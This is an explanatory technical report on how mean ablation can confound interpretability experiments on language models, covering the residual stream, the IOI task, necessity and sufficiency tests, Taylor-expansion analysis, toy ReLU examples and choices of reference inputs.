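# Mean-field disruption as a confound in activation ablation experiments on language models

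## What an ablation experiment claims, and what can go wrong with an average

Activation ablation is a method in mechanistic interpretability for finding out what one part of a neural network does. A researcher runs the network on some input, replaces that part's output with another value, often its average output, and measures how the network's behaviour changes. Later parts of the network still process the average, and it can disrupt them in ways unrelated to the task under study. Mean-field disruption is the share of the damage that arises in this way. It confounds the experiment because a drop in performance looks the same whether it comes from this disruption or from losing the part's contribution to the task.

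### Components and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-2 and nearly every large language model since, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). A stack of layers then processes these vectors. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and move information between token positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block contains many neurons and processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, the model studied in much of this literature, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

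How these pieces communicate matters for ablation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this in terms that later papers adopted. Each head or block reads from the residual stream, a running sum of vectors, and adds its own output back into it. The stream does no processing of its own, so it is just the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A later head therefore receives an earlier head's output only as part of this sum.

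Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use the word "component" for anything that adds its output to the stream: an attention layer, a single head, an MLP block or a neuron. After the last layer, the stream at position $k$ is

$$r_k = \sum_i C^i_k,$$

where $C^i_k$ is the output of component $i$ at that position. The model rescales $r_k$ and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, which yields a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the model predicts that token next.

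A component can help with a prediction in two ways. It can add a vector that directly raises the logit of the right token, which Rushing and Nanda call its direct effect, or it can add an intermediate result that a later component uses. Ablation measures both at once. This is useful because many important components never affect the output directly, but it also means that the measurement includes whatever later components do with the replacement activation.

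### A task, a score and a replacement value

An ablation experiment needs a task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced one that researchers still use, indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary", because the task is to give the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects.

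The main score was the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is positive when the model gives the right name, "Mary", a higher probability than the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. The difference was positive on 99.3% of the prompts.

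The logit difference depends only on the logits of the two names, not on those of any other word in the vocabulary. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, and in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) the same model got 79.7% of IOI prompts right, presumably because some third word can have a higher logit than both names. An ablation that lowers both names' logits equally doesn't change the logit difference, even if it badly damages the prediction as a whole.

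Then there is the replacement itself. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(x, a)$ for the output of model $\mathcal{M}$ on input $x$ when component $\mathcal{A}$ has the value $a$ in place of its normal value $\mathcal{A}(x)$. The measured importance of the component is the gap in performance between this altered model and the intact one. Nobody can avoid choosing $a$. A transformer has no null value for a component's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, so every ablation must write something in its place. Four choices recur:

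- Zero ablation inserts a vector of zeros, $a = 0$.
- Mean ablation inserts the component's average output over a reference set of inputs, $a = \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{A}(X')]$.
- Resample ablation inserts the output that the component produced on another input, $a = \mathcal{A}(X')$.
- Optimal ablation inserts the constant $a^*$ that keeps the altered model's predictions as close as possible, on average, to those of the intact model.

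Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zero, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls an arbitrary value because there is no reason to expect zero to be a component's resting state. Suppose a head adds nearly the same large vector on every input, plus a small part that varies. Zero ablation removes both parts, even though later layers may depend on the constant one. Wang and colleagues gave this as their reason for preferring mean ablation, and reported that zero ablation gave them noisy results. Mean ablation keeps what is constant across the reference set and removes what varies. With a well-chosen set, it can remove the information about which name a head is passing on while keeping the information that it is passing on a name.

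In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call the mean only "slightly more principled" than zero, which seems about right. Using the mean fixes one defect of zero ablation, but the network may never produce the mean, or anything like it, on a real input.

### Two questions about a circuit

Researchers usually study individual heads to find a circuit, which is a subset of components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for IOI. Ablation can test such a proposal in two opposite ways.

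To test whether a circuit is necessary for a behaviour, the researcher ablates the circuit, leaves the rest of the model alone, and checks whether the behaviour collapses. To test whether the circuit is sufficient, the researcher ablates everything outside it and checks whether the behaviour survives. The share of the behaviour that survives this second test is the circuit's faithfulness.

Mechanistic Validity, a project website that sorts the field's existing methods into criteria for judging claims about circuits, puts both as ratios. For a behaviour score $f$, such as the logit difference, the formulas in Mechanistic Validity's *Internal Validity*, a page dated May 2026, amount to

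$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{f_{\text{full}} - f_{\text{circuit ablated}}}{f_{\text{full}}}, \qquad R = \frac{f_{\text{circuit only}}}{f_{\text{full}}}.$$

If ablating a circuit reduces the full model's logit difference from 3.56 to 0.89, the circuit's necessity is 0.75. If ablating everything else instead leaves a logit difference of 2.67, $R$ is also 0.75, but it measures how much of the logit difference remains when only the circuit is intact, rather than how much is lost when the circuit is ablated.

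Neither result implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with logic gates. If a third component needs both A and B (an AND gate), ablating either one breaks the behaviour, yet neither is enough alone. If it needs only one of them (an OR gate), ablating either one alone changes nothing, because the other is enough. Transformers contain OR-like arrangements. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads that normally copy the right name to the output in IOI, other heads took over the copying. So a component can contribute to a task even if ablating it has little effect.

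The two tests also differ in how many activations they replace. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit matter only at certain token positions, and these make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs. A necessity test overwrites those pairs, while a sufficiency test by mean ablation overwrites the other 98.9% with averages. If the averages themselves do harm, a circuit will look more necessary than it is in the first test and less sufficient than it is in the second.

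### The mean-field confound

The phrase "mean-field confound" comes from Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I5*, which concerns whether an ablation effect reflects the loss of the target's own computation or collateral disruption elsewhere. When a researcher replaces a component's activation with the dataset mean, all downstream components receive the mean vector. That vector carries average content from the training distribution, some of which may be relevant to the task, so it can suppress or amplify later effects unrelated to what the target computes. This can result in "cascade failures". Under the criterion's decision rule, the researcher also runs zero and resample ablation and compares the results with those of mean ablation.

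*Criterion I5* reports no experiment, names no model in which this happened, and does not estimate the size of the effect. It therefore gives a reason to check for the problem, but not to assume that it affects any particular result.

The wording is also too loose, because a changed signal downstream cannot by itself be the confound. Every ablation changes the signal to later components, and a genuine loss of information can do its damage through that change. For example, if a later head depends on information about which name appeared twice, and the ablated head supplied it, the later head's failure is a real effect of losing that information.

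Li and Janson draw a better distinction, between deletion and spoofing. In deletion, performance falls because the replacement removed information about the current input. In spoofing, it falls because the replacement inserted wrong information. Spoofing can make the model treat the input as if it were a different input. It can also make the model treat the input in a way it never treated any training example, because the inserted value conflicts with the information the remaining components still carry. For example, an average over heads' outputs for hundreds of names might weakly promote all of those names at once, or it might act as a signal that no single name produces. Mean-field disruption is roughly the spoofing caused by replacing an activation with a mean.

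In this report, "mean-field" means only the average signal that later components receive. The ablation confound does not depend on the term's meanings in other fields. In physics, mean-field theory simplifies a system of many interacting bodies by replacing all the forces on one of them with an average force. In deep learning theory, the term usually refers to very wide networks. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), for example, uses it for a limit of infinite width in which a distribution over parameters replaces the individual weights.

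A third use is closer to ablation. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) replaces the output of every attention head with an average that depends on the context but not on the order of its tokens, and treats the resulting rise in loss as a measure of how contextual the prediction is. As in other experiments that substitute an average, some of the rise could come from the substitute itself.

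### Other names for the problem

Most papers that discuss the problem don't use the phrase "mean-field confound", and their terms differ slightly in meaning. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use "divergent" for internal states unlike those the network produces on ordinary inputs. They found such states after three common kinds of intervention, though mean ablation was not among them. They argue that divergence is harmless to many claims when it lies in directions that later computation ignores, but "pernicious" when it activates pathways that natural inputs leave dormant.

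*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) examines how often the pernicious kind occurs in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual downstream units leaving their natural range. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one optimised type of intervention on subject–verb agreement. The low figures are mildly reassuring, but the interventions studied push the model towards a chosen answer, whereas ablation removes a component. The paper's check for out-of-range units can also miss cases where each unit stays in range and only the combination is strange.

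Rushing and Nanda define "downstream breakage" by comparing the change in the right token's logit with the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head contributed 0.5 directly. If the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, later components have made up 0.3, which Rushing and Nanda call self-repair. If the logit falls by 0.8, later components have lowered it by a further 0.3, which is breakage, an effect they name but set aside. Breakage alone doesn't reveal its cause, because a later component can do worse when it lacks information it needs (deletion) or when the replacement gives it misleading information (spoofing).

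### From damage to function

Rushing and Nanda state the usual expectation behind ablation, which is that, ideally, ablating a head that is critical for a task harms performance on that task. It does not follow that a head is critical because ablating it harms performance, though a researcher who has just watched a score fall wants to draw that conclusion.

Inferring what a component does from the effect of ablating it can fail even when nothing is wrong with the replacement value. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) imagine a neuron that detects the word "dog". Ablating it may make a model less likely to choose "is" over "are" after a singular subject, but we learn nothing general from the neuron about how the model handles grammatical agreement. The ablation removes information that the model used, but it would be a mistake to describe the neuron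 as a general detector of singular subjects.

Mean-ablation results usually rest on the inference that if averaging X made performance fall, X computes the task. This inference can fail even when X plays no part in the task. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a method from Redwood Research for testing interpretability hypotheses, describes a hypothetical model that predicts a number and contains a module irrelevant to the task. By accident, the model gives larger answers when that module is set to its mean, a value that never occurred in training. Averaging the module therefore harms performance on data where the model already guesses too high and improves it on data where the model guesses too low.

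## How inserting an average disturbs later layers

To see what mean ablation does to a network, split the component's activation on prompt $x$ into two parts:

$$a(x) = m + d(x), \qquad m = \mathbb{E}[a(X)].$$

Here $m$ is the mean activation over the reference set, and the variation $d(x)$ is what remains of this prompt's activation after subtracting $m$. The variation averages to zero over the reference set by construction. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) use the same split in *Thinking Sparks!* when they discuss how to ablate attention heads in reasoning models. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $d(x)$.

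*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts this as an advantage, since mean ablation can leave generic grammar processing alone, for example. In one sense, mean ablation also adds nothing new to the network, because the vector $m$ was already part of the activation on every prompt. If the test prompts come from the same distribution as the reference set, the component's average output to later layers doesn't change, but every prompt now gets exactly that average.

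### How the mean differs from a real activation

The first difference is that the mean $m$ may lie where no real activation does. For example, if a component's activations form a ring, their mean is in the empty middle. *Causal scrubbing* objects to mean ablation partly for this reason.

How common this is depends on the component. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, plotted the activations of individual attention neurons (single coordinates of a head's output, before the head writes to the residual stream). In RoBERTa they found a neuron with two peaks, neither at zero, but most neurons had a single peak around zero, and for those the mean is close to the most common value. When they fixed a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B at their means, the model predicted the next token correctly 49.7% of the time, compared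 with 51.3% when they fixed each neuron at its most common value. So for single neurons the location problem looks real but small. But a head's whole output has many coordinates, and their combination can be unusual even when each value is common on its own.

A small circuit from Grant and colleagues shows the effect an unusual location can have. Three ReLU neurons receive a vector of four numbers. (A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.) The circuit assigns the input to class A if the three outputs sum to more than zero. Inputs of class A produce one of two vectors, $(1,0,1,0)$ or $(0,1,1,0)$, for which the outputs sum to 0.25 and 0.5 respectively.

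Grant and colleagues built the circuit to study an intervention that adds the difference between two class means, but we can also easily try mean ablation on it. The average of the two class-A vectors is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, and all three neurons output zero on this vector. One neuron responds to the first class-A vector and another to the second, but the average is too weak to activate either. The circuit therefore stops recognising class A, even though averaging removed only the information about which of the two vectors the input had produced, and both represent class A.

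As one remedy, Grant and colleagues discuss moving an altered activation back into the convex hull of the real ones, which is the set of all their weighted averages. This fixes the problem they constructed, but it can't fix the disruption caused by inserting the mean, because the mean is itself a weighted average and so is already in the hull.

The second difference is length. Expanding the square gives $|a|^2 = |m|^2 + 2\,m\cdot d + |d|^2$, and the middle term averages to zero because $d$ does. Hence

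$$\mathbb{E}|a(X)|^2 = |m|^2 + \mathbb{E}|d(X)|^2,$$

where the last term is the total variance, the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. Unless the activation never varies, $m$ is shorter than the typical (root-mean-square) activation. The gap can be large in high dimensions. Take a component with 64 coordinates, each with mean 0.5 and variance 1. Then $|m|^2 = 16$ and the total variance is 64, so a typical activation has length about 8.9 and the mean has length 4. Individual activations can still be shorter than the mean. A component that outputs 0 or 2 equally often has a mean of 1, which is longer than half of its outputs.

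The effect on the residual stream is less clear-cut. Write the stream as $a(x) + b(x)$, where $b$ is the sum of everything else in it. Replacing $a$ by $m$ changes the average squared length of the stream by

$$-\,\mathbb{E}|d|^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[d\cdot b].$$

Mean ablation reduces the norm of the residual stream if the ablated component varies independently of the rest, but it can increase the norm if the component tends to cancel other components' outputs. The next layer rescales the stream before using it, so either change alters the weight of every other component's contribution.

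The third difference is that $m$ is no longer consistent with the other components' activations on the same prompt. Suppose two components always have the same value as each other on a given prompt, and that value is $-1$, 0 or 1 equally often. The mean is 0, which is an ordinary value for either component. But if a researcher replaces only the first component's value with the mean, the pair can have values such as $(0, 1)$, which never occur without the ablation. A pair of later neurons that detect a difference between the two components would normally be inactive on every prompt, but would now respond on two thirds of them. Checking that the inserted value is plausible for the first component does not catch this, because only the combination is implausible.

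Li and Janson argue that this third problem is nearly unavoidable. The values of other neurons in a layer typically almost determine a neuron's value, so almost any replacement puts the network in a state that would practically never occur naturally. As with harmless divergence, though, an unusual combination causes no spoofing if later layers respond to the replacement as they would to the original value.

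### Expanding the effect on later layers

Let $F_x(v)$ be the score on prompt $x$, for example the logit difference, when the component has the value $v$ and all later layers run as usual. The damage from mean ablation on this prompt is $F_x(a(x)) - F_x(m)$. If $F_x$ is smooth and the variation is not too large, a second-order Taylor expansion around $m$, averaged over prompts, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[F_X(a(X)) - F_X(m)\big] \;\approx\; \sum_i \mathrm{Cov}(g_i, d_i) \;+\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[d^\top H d\big].$$

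At $m$, the gradient $g$ measures how fast the score rises with each coordinate of the activation, and the matrix $H$ of second derivatives measures how the score curves. Both depend on the prompt.

The covariance term is positive when the component tends to move in the direction that helps on each prompt. Suppose a head writes $+1$ along an axis that favours "Mary" over "John" when the right answer is "Mary", and $-1$ when it is "John". Moving up the axis raises the score on the first kind of prompt and lowers it on the second, so the gradients are $+1$ and $-1$ respectively. If both kinds are equally common, the head's mean output is 0 and the covariance is 1. Replacing the head's output with its mean therefore lowers the score by one logit. This drop is what a researcher wants to measure, because the head was carrying the answer.

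If the gradient is the same on every prompt, this term is zero even if later layers are very sensitive to the component, because increases in the score on some prompts cancel decreases on others.

The curvature term is positive if the score has a dip at $m$, so that real activations on either side score higher than the average, and negative if the score has a peak there. Neither case requires the component's output to be correct. When the term is negative, mean ablation can improve the score even if the component was doing no harm.

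Inserting an average can also trigger a response that hides a component's importance. *Causal scrubbing* describes a toy model trained with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training. The model normally uses modules M1 and M2, but if M2 is zero it switches to a backup, M3, which works almost as well. If M2's mean is zero, mean ablation causes the model to switch to M3, and M2 appears unimportant.

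First-order analyses ignore the curvature that could make inserting an average harmful. *Evidence-RL* (2026), a paper on visual reasoning, uses such an analysis to explain why replacing part of an image's representation with a nearby average causes fewer artefacts than replacing it with zeros or noise. To first order, the artefact is the gradient times the distance between the replacement and an ideal baseline, so a replacement equal to the baseline causes none. In the paper's comparison, mean replacement discriminated best, with an AUC of 0.669 against 0.641 for zeros and 0.629 for noise (0.5 is chance). This modest advantage fits the first-order account.

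The covariance and curvature terms correspond only roughly to lost information and disruption, respectively, because each term can include some of the other effect.

Genuine use of a component's information can be nonlinear. For example, a component might output $+1$ or $-1$, equally often, when a name is repeated and 0 when none is, and a later layer might square this value to detect repetition. The mean is 0, where the slope of the square is also 0, so the covariance term vanishes and the entire effect of losing the information appears as curvature.

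Disruption can also show up in the covariance term. Suppose the later layers use $a$ only to subtract $(a - b)^2$ from the score, where $b$ is another component that equals $a$ on every real prompt, so the penalty is normally zero. If $V$ is the variance of $a$, replacing $a$ with its mean lowers the score by $V$ on average, entirely because the inserted value no longer matches $b$. But the expansion gives a covariance term of $2V$ and a curvature term of $-V$. A researcher who read the covariance term as lost information and the curvature term as disruption would overstate the information lost and wrongly conclude that the disruption had helped.

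The expansion also fails when the variation is large or the later layers respond abruptly. A ReLU neuron is linear on either side of the point where it switches on, so a function built from ReLU neurons can have a second derivative of zero almost everywhere and still be far from linear.

### Why the disturbance needs nonlinearity

Suppose instead that everything downstream is affine, which means linear apart from an added constant:

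$$F_x(v) = M_x v + c_x.$$

The matrix $M_x$ and the constant $c_x$ may depend on the prompt, but not on the inserted value. Now resample from an independently chosen prompt $X'$ and average the output over all choices:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[F_x(a(X'))\big] = M_x\,\mathbb{E}[a(X')] + c_x = M_x m + c_x = F_x(m).$$

If every step between the ablated component and the output is linear, mean ablation gives exactly the average output of resample ablation, which inserts real activations from other prompts. This holds on every prompt. Inserting the mean can therefore cause extra disturbance only if at least one of those steps is nonlinear.

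This argument predates its use on language models. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) approximated what a model would predict with some of its input features missing. They first averaged the model's predictions over possible values of the missing features. They then replaced that average with a single prediction, made with the missing features set to their averages, which takes less computation. They labelled this second step "assume model linearity".

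Li and Janson give a related result for activations. If the downstream computation is linear in the component, with a matrix that varies independently of the component's value, the mean is the constant that minimizes the squared distance from the original output. They add that most downstream computation is highly nonlinear, in which case the mean can be an arbitrarily poor choice.

A forum comment, *Would you ever really want mean ablation except as a cheaper approximation*, calls mean ablation an approximation to resample ablation, which itself approximates the model's typical behaviour over some distribution. Mean ablation matches the average resampled output exactly when the output is an affine function of the ablated activation. Otherwise, to second order, the average resampled output on prompt $x$ exceeds the mean-ablated output by $\tfrac12 \mathrm{tr}(H_x\Sigma)$, where $H_x$ is the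 matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation and $\Sigma$ is the activation's covariance matrix. The first-order term averages to zero because the inserted activation comes from an unrelated prompt, so its variation is uncorrelated with the gradient.

In an affine network, mean ablation gives the same logits as resampling does on average, but scores that are nonlinear in the logits, such as accuracy, probability and cross-entropy loss, can still differ. If resampling gives a logit difference of 3 half the time and $-1$ otherwise, mean ablation gives a logit difference of 1. Accuracy is then 50% under resampling and 100% under mean ablation. A researcher who compares the two ablations by accuracy may therefore find a gap that disrupted layers did not cause. Comparing average logit differences avoids this problem.

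Mechanistic Validity appears to get the role of linearity wrong. *Criterion I5* restricts its point about the mean vector's average content to "components with linear operations". If "linear operations" refers to the ablated component, the condition adds nothing, because the mean of a component's outputs is their average whether or not the component is linear. If it refers to the later components, the condition is backwards, because the extra disturbance disappears when those components are affine. An affine layer passes $m$ along just as it did in the intact model, where $m$ was part of every activation.

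The criterion also describes mean ablation as changing the "mean-field signal" to all downstream heads. Taken literally, this description fits zero ablation better, because zero ablation subtracts $m$ from what those heads receive. With a matching reference set, mean ablation preserves the average signal and removes the variation around it. The average changes only after a nonlinear layer processes the result. The confound is still real, but the criterion's explanation of it should include this nonlinear step.

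A transformer has three main sources of nonlinearity: the neurons in its MLP blocks, the rescaling of the residual stream before each layer, and the attention pattern, which sets how much a head reads from each token. An attention head is a linear function of the stream if the attention pattern and rescaling are fixed, but the pattern itself depends nonlinearly on the stream. Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens, and an earlier component makes the first token's attention score either equal to the second's or 4 higher, equally often. The head then gives the first token 50% or 98% of its attention, an average of 74%. Inserting the mean difference of 2 gives the first token 88% on every prompt. That is 14 percentage points above the true average, close to the 16 predicted by the curvature formula.

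Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, measured how nonlinear the later layers are together. They took the residual stream activations after the first layer at the last token of two prompts, and interpolated linearly between them in 50 even steps. At each step they ran the remaining layers and recorded how far the final activation had moved. In an affine network this distance would grow steadily.

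For unrelated prompts, the change in the model's output hardly grew at first, then jumped, then levelled off. Across 1,000 pairs of prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and later in training, while in untrained models the change was close to linear. The main experiments used Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

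The midpoint of such a line is the average of two real activations, and the jump tends to be around the middle, so an average can land where the output is most sensitive to small changes. But the flat stretches near real activations help ablation, because a small displacement there often has almost no effect. Averaging one head out of 144 usually shifts the stream much less than moving it halfway to another prompt's activation, and may well stay within a flat stretch. The midpoint experiments also don't test points as far inside the cloud of activations as a full mean. An average of $n$ independent activations has an expected squared length of $|m|^2$ plus $1/n$ of the total variance, so a midpoint keeps half of the variance, while a mean over thousands of prompts keeps practically none.

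### A component that the model never uses

The confound is easiest to see in a case where there is no information to lose. Let a component output $a = 0$ or $a = 2$, equally often, and suppose that the model's answer doesn't depend on which. Downstream, two neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a)$, which add up to $|a - 1|$. A third neuron in a later layer takes this sum and computes

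$$h(a) = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - |a - 1|),$$

and the model adds $-4h(a)$ to the logit of the correct answer.

On every real prompt $|a - 1| = 1$, so the third neuron's input is $-0.5$ and its output is 0. The component's mean is 1. Inserting this mean makes $|a - 1| = 0$ and $h = 0.5$, and the correct logit falls by 2 on every prompt.

| Inserted value | $h$ | Change in the correct logit |
|---|---|---|
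| 0 (real, and also zero ablation) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (real) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (mean ablation) | 0.5 | $-2$ |

In a model with a normal logit difference of 3.56, as in GPT-2 small on IOI, this would give the component a necessity of 0.56, and a researcher might well report it as a major part of the circuit. Yet the entire effect is spoofing, because the model does not use the component. Fixing it at 0 or at 2 changes nothing, even though either constant removes just as much information about the prompt as the mean does.

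Each of the first two neurons outputs 0 on half of the real prompts, so both stay within their usual ranges throughout. But they never both output 0 on the same real prompt, and the third neuron responds to that combination.

The damage also depends on the mix of prompts in the reference set. If only 20% of the prompts produced a 2, the mean would be 0.4 and the third neuron would stay off. At 30%, the mean would be 0.6 and the correct logit would fall by 0.4. The same component can therefore look irrelevant or important depending on how often each of two equally harmless values occurs.

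It is unclear whether training would produce such a neuron, since training would neither reward nor penalise a neuron that never responds to a real prompt. The example proves that such a case is possible, but not that it is common.

### Averaging many components at once

Circuit tests rarely average a single component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* defines mean ablation for a whole set $S$: during the forward pass, every component in $S$ is clamped, at each token position, to its own mean for that position. The residual stream then loses the sum of all the variations. The average squared size of this loss is

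$$\mathbb{E}\Big|\sum_{i\in S} d_i\Big|^2 = \sum_{i\in S}\mathbb{E}|d_i|^2 + \sum_{i\neq j}\mathbb{E}[d_i\cdot d_j].$$

Suppose that each of 100 components typically differs from its average by a vector of length 1. If the components vary independently, replacing them all with their averages moves the residual stream by about 10. If they all vary in the same direction, it moves the stream by 100, and if they tend to cancel one another, by less than 10. Even if replacing one component keeps the stream within the region around a real activation where later layers' outputs change little, replacing a hundred may push it out of that region.

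The loss of length also accumulates as more components are averaged. Suppose the stream has an average squared length of 100, and one independently varying component accounts for 1 of it. Replacing this component with its average shortens the stream by 0.5%, which hardly matters. If the averaged components together account for 75, the length drops from 10 to 5, and rescaling then doubles the weight of whatever remains. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* measured this kind of amplification in heavily pruned models, mostly with zero ablation.

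Then there are the interactions. In the second-order expansion, the curvature term for a set contains one term for each component and one for each pair. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit form 325 pairs, and all 144 heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296. Ablating components one at a time says nothing about the pairs. To see this, give the toy model a second component that also outputs 0 or 2, independently of the first, and change the third neuron to

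$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - |a_1 - 1| - |a_2 - 1|).$$

On real prompts, a neuron in a later layer receives an input of $-1.5$ and is off. Replacing the output of either of two earlier components with its average raises this input to $-0.5$. The neuron stays off, so each replacement looks harmless on its own. Replacing both outputs raises the input to $0.5$, which turns the neuron on and lowers the correct token's logit by 2.

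Averaging more components can sometimes reduce the disruption. In the earlier example of two components that always agree, averaging one creates a mismatch, and averaging the other as well removes it. Harmful effects can also offset each other by chance or through selection. A commenter on *Weight-Sparse Circuits* warns that in a large network, a search over which parts to ablate can find sets of important nodes whose effects cancel exactly as needed to produce the right answer.

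Clamping also determines which parts of the network can react. A clamped component outputs its mean value whatever happens upstream, so it doesn't respond to the disturbance or pass it on. In a necessity test, the rest of the model can react, and its responses can increase or reduce the measured damage. In a sufficiency test, only the circuit can react. Its input is then a residual stream in which nearly every other contribution is constant, a condition that never occurred in training.

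## Choosing what to average over and where to insert it

Papers that use mean ablation differ widely in which inputs they average over and where they insert the mean. These choices determine which information remains after the ablation and what later layers receive in place of the original activation. Two researchers can therefore ablate the same head in the same model and measure different things.

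### The reference inputs

An imaginary head that tracks names in IOI prompts writes three numbers. The first is 1 if the first name of the opening pair has appeared again, the second is 1 if the second name has, and the third is 1 if the current token is a name. At the second "John" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the head writes $(0, 1, 1)$.

Wang and colleagues averaged over what they called ABC prompts, which fill the IOI templates with three different names, so that nobody is mentioned twice. Other reference sets would give this head a different average:

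| Reference inputs | Average inserted | What later layers still receive |
|---|---|---|
| General text | about $(0.01, 0.01, 0.05)$ | Almost nothing about names |
| IOI prompts, either name repeated equally often | $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$ | There is a name here, and some name repeats |
| IOI prompts, second name always repeated | $(0, 1, 1)$ | The second name repeats, whether or not it does |
| ABC prompts | $(0, 0, 1)$ | There is a name here, and no name repeats |

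If later layers use only the fact that some name has come up twice, this head looks important under the ABC average and may look useless under the balanced IOI average, which preserves that information. The one-sided average in the third row is worse because it changes nothing on half of the test prompts and points to the wrong name on the other half.

Averaging over general text removes the most information, including the context that defines the task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) averaged this way in small models whose weights are mostly zero and which were trained on Python code. They deleted a neuron or channel by fixing it at its average over the whole training distribution at every token position, and searched for the smallest circuit that could still do each of 20 simple tasks. In one task, the model must close a string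 with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task includes one neuron that detects quotation marks of either kind and another that tells the two kinds apart.

The search probably kept the first neuron because of the reference set. Every prompt in the task has an opening quotation mark, so averaging over task prompts separately at each position would have preserved the detector's signal, and the search could have dropped the neuron. The average over all code is low because most tokens aren't quotation marks. It may also be a value the neuron never takes, since only about one in four activations is nonzero in these models.

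Counterfactual prompts, such as the ABC prompts, keep the form of the task and change the fact under study. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) used prompts in which every worked sum is one too high, so that the model learns to add one. It then replaced the outputs of the heads responsible, at the final equals sign, with their averages over 100 ordinary sums. The model gave the off-by-one answer 0% of the time and the ordinary answer 100% of the time. Zero ablation and an ablation tailored to each prompt gave the same results. The methods may still differ in ways that scores of 0% and 100% don't show, but general damage would be unlikely to leave the model's arithmetic perfect.

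*Induction Meets Biology* (2026), which studies how protein language models find repeated segments, compared four ways of creating counterfactual sequences, including masking amino acids and swapping them for others. The choice seemed to matter moderately. It affected how many components a circuit needed to reach 85% faithfulness more than it affected the underlying mechanism, which is mildly reassuring for claims about mechanism but less so for claims about circuit size.

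### Balanced averages and borrowed ones

A reference set also contains a mix of outcomes, and the most common outcome dominates the mean. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Gemma 3 27B to judge its own answers to trivia questions. The model had answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. It approved 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. At those rates, about 91% of a random sample would be approvals. If a direction in the activations had the value $+1$ for approval and $-1$ for rejection, its mean over that sample would be about 0.8, and inserting that mean would push the model towards approval on every question.

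To avoid this, the researchers averaged over 200 trials, 50 for each combination of right or wrong answer and approval or rejection. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) similarly averaged over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, which studies how Gemma states its confidence in an answer. Both studies kept these trials separate from the test set.

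Both also warn that the average doesn't represent "medium confidence", just as averaging the word vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" doesn't give a vector for "mediocre". Both conclude that the ablation replaces information about the trial with an uninformative average. That conclusion seems too quick. If the average doesn't represent medium confidence, it is unclear what later layers do with it, and it may well have an effect of its own. Balancing the trials also moves the average towards the midpoint between the two groups, and in the interpolations of Janiak and colleagues the output tended to change fastest near the midpoint. Balancing therefore removes one bias but doesn't make the average harmless.

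The confidence study checked whether its average looked unusual. At layer 25, the average had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the activations it replaced and 99.5% of their length. But 95% of pairs of real activations also had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. Because cosine similarity hardly distinguishes one trial from another, it can't rule out an odd value in the small part of the activation that differs between trials.

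Some averages come from a different kind of input altogether. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, ran models on Hindi text while fixing certain neurons at their average on English text, and the other way round. The neurons in question were associated with a language in its native script but not with the same language in a romanised version. The score was perplexity, which is lower when a model finds text more predictable. The table gives perplexity after the ablation divided by perplexity before it:

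| Model | Hindi text, English averages | English text, Hindi averages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.31 | 1.50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.74 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.68 | 5.21 |

Taken at face value, the ablation made the smallest Llama model more than three times better at Hindi. Verma and colleagues looked at the output and found that the model had switched to fluent English. In the 8B model, some continuations switched to other languages, such as Bengali, and Verma and colleagues blame this for the sharp rise. (A switch to English can only lower perplexity if the score covers the model's own continuation. On a fixed Hindi text it should raise it.)

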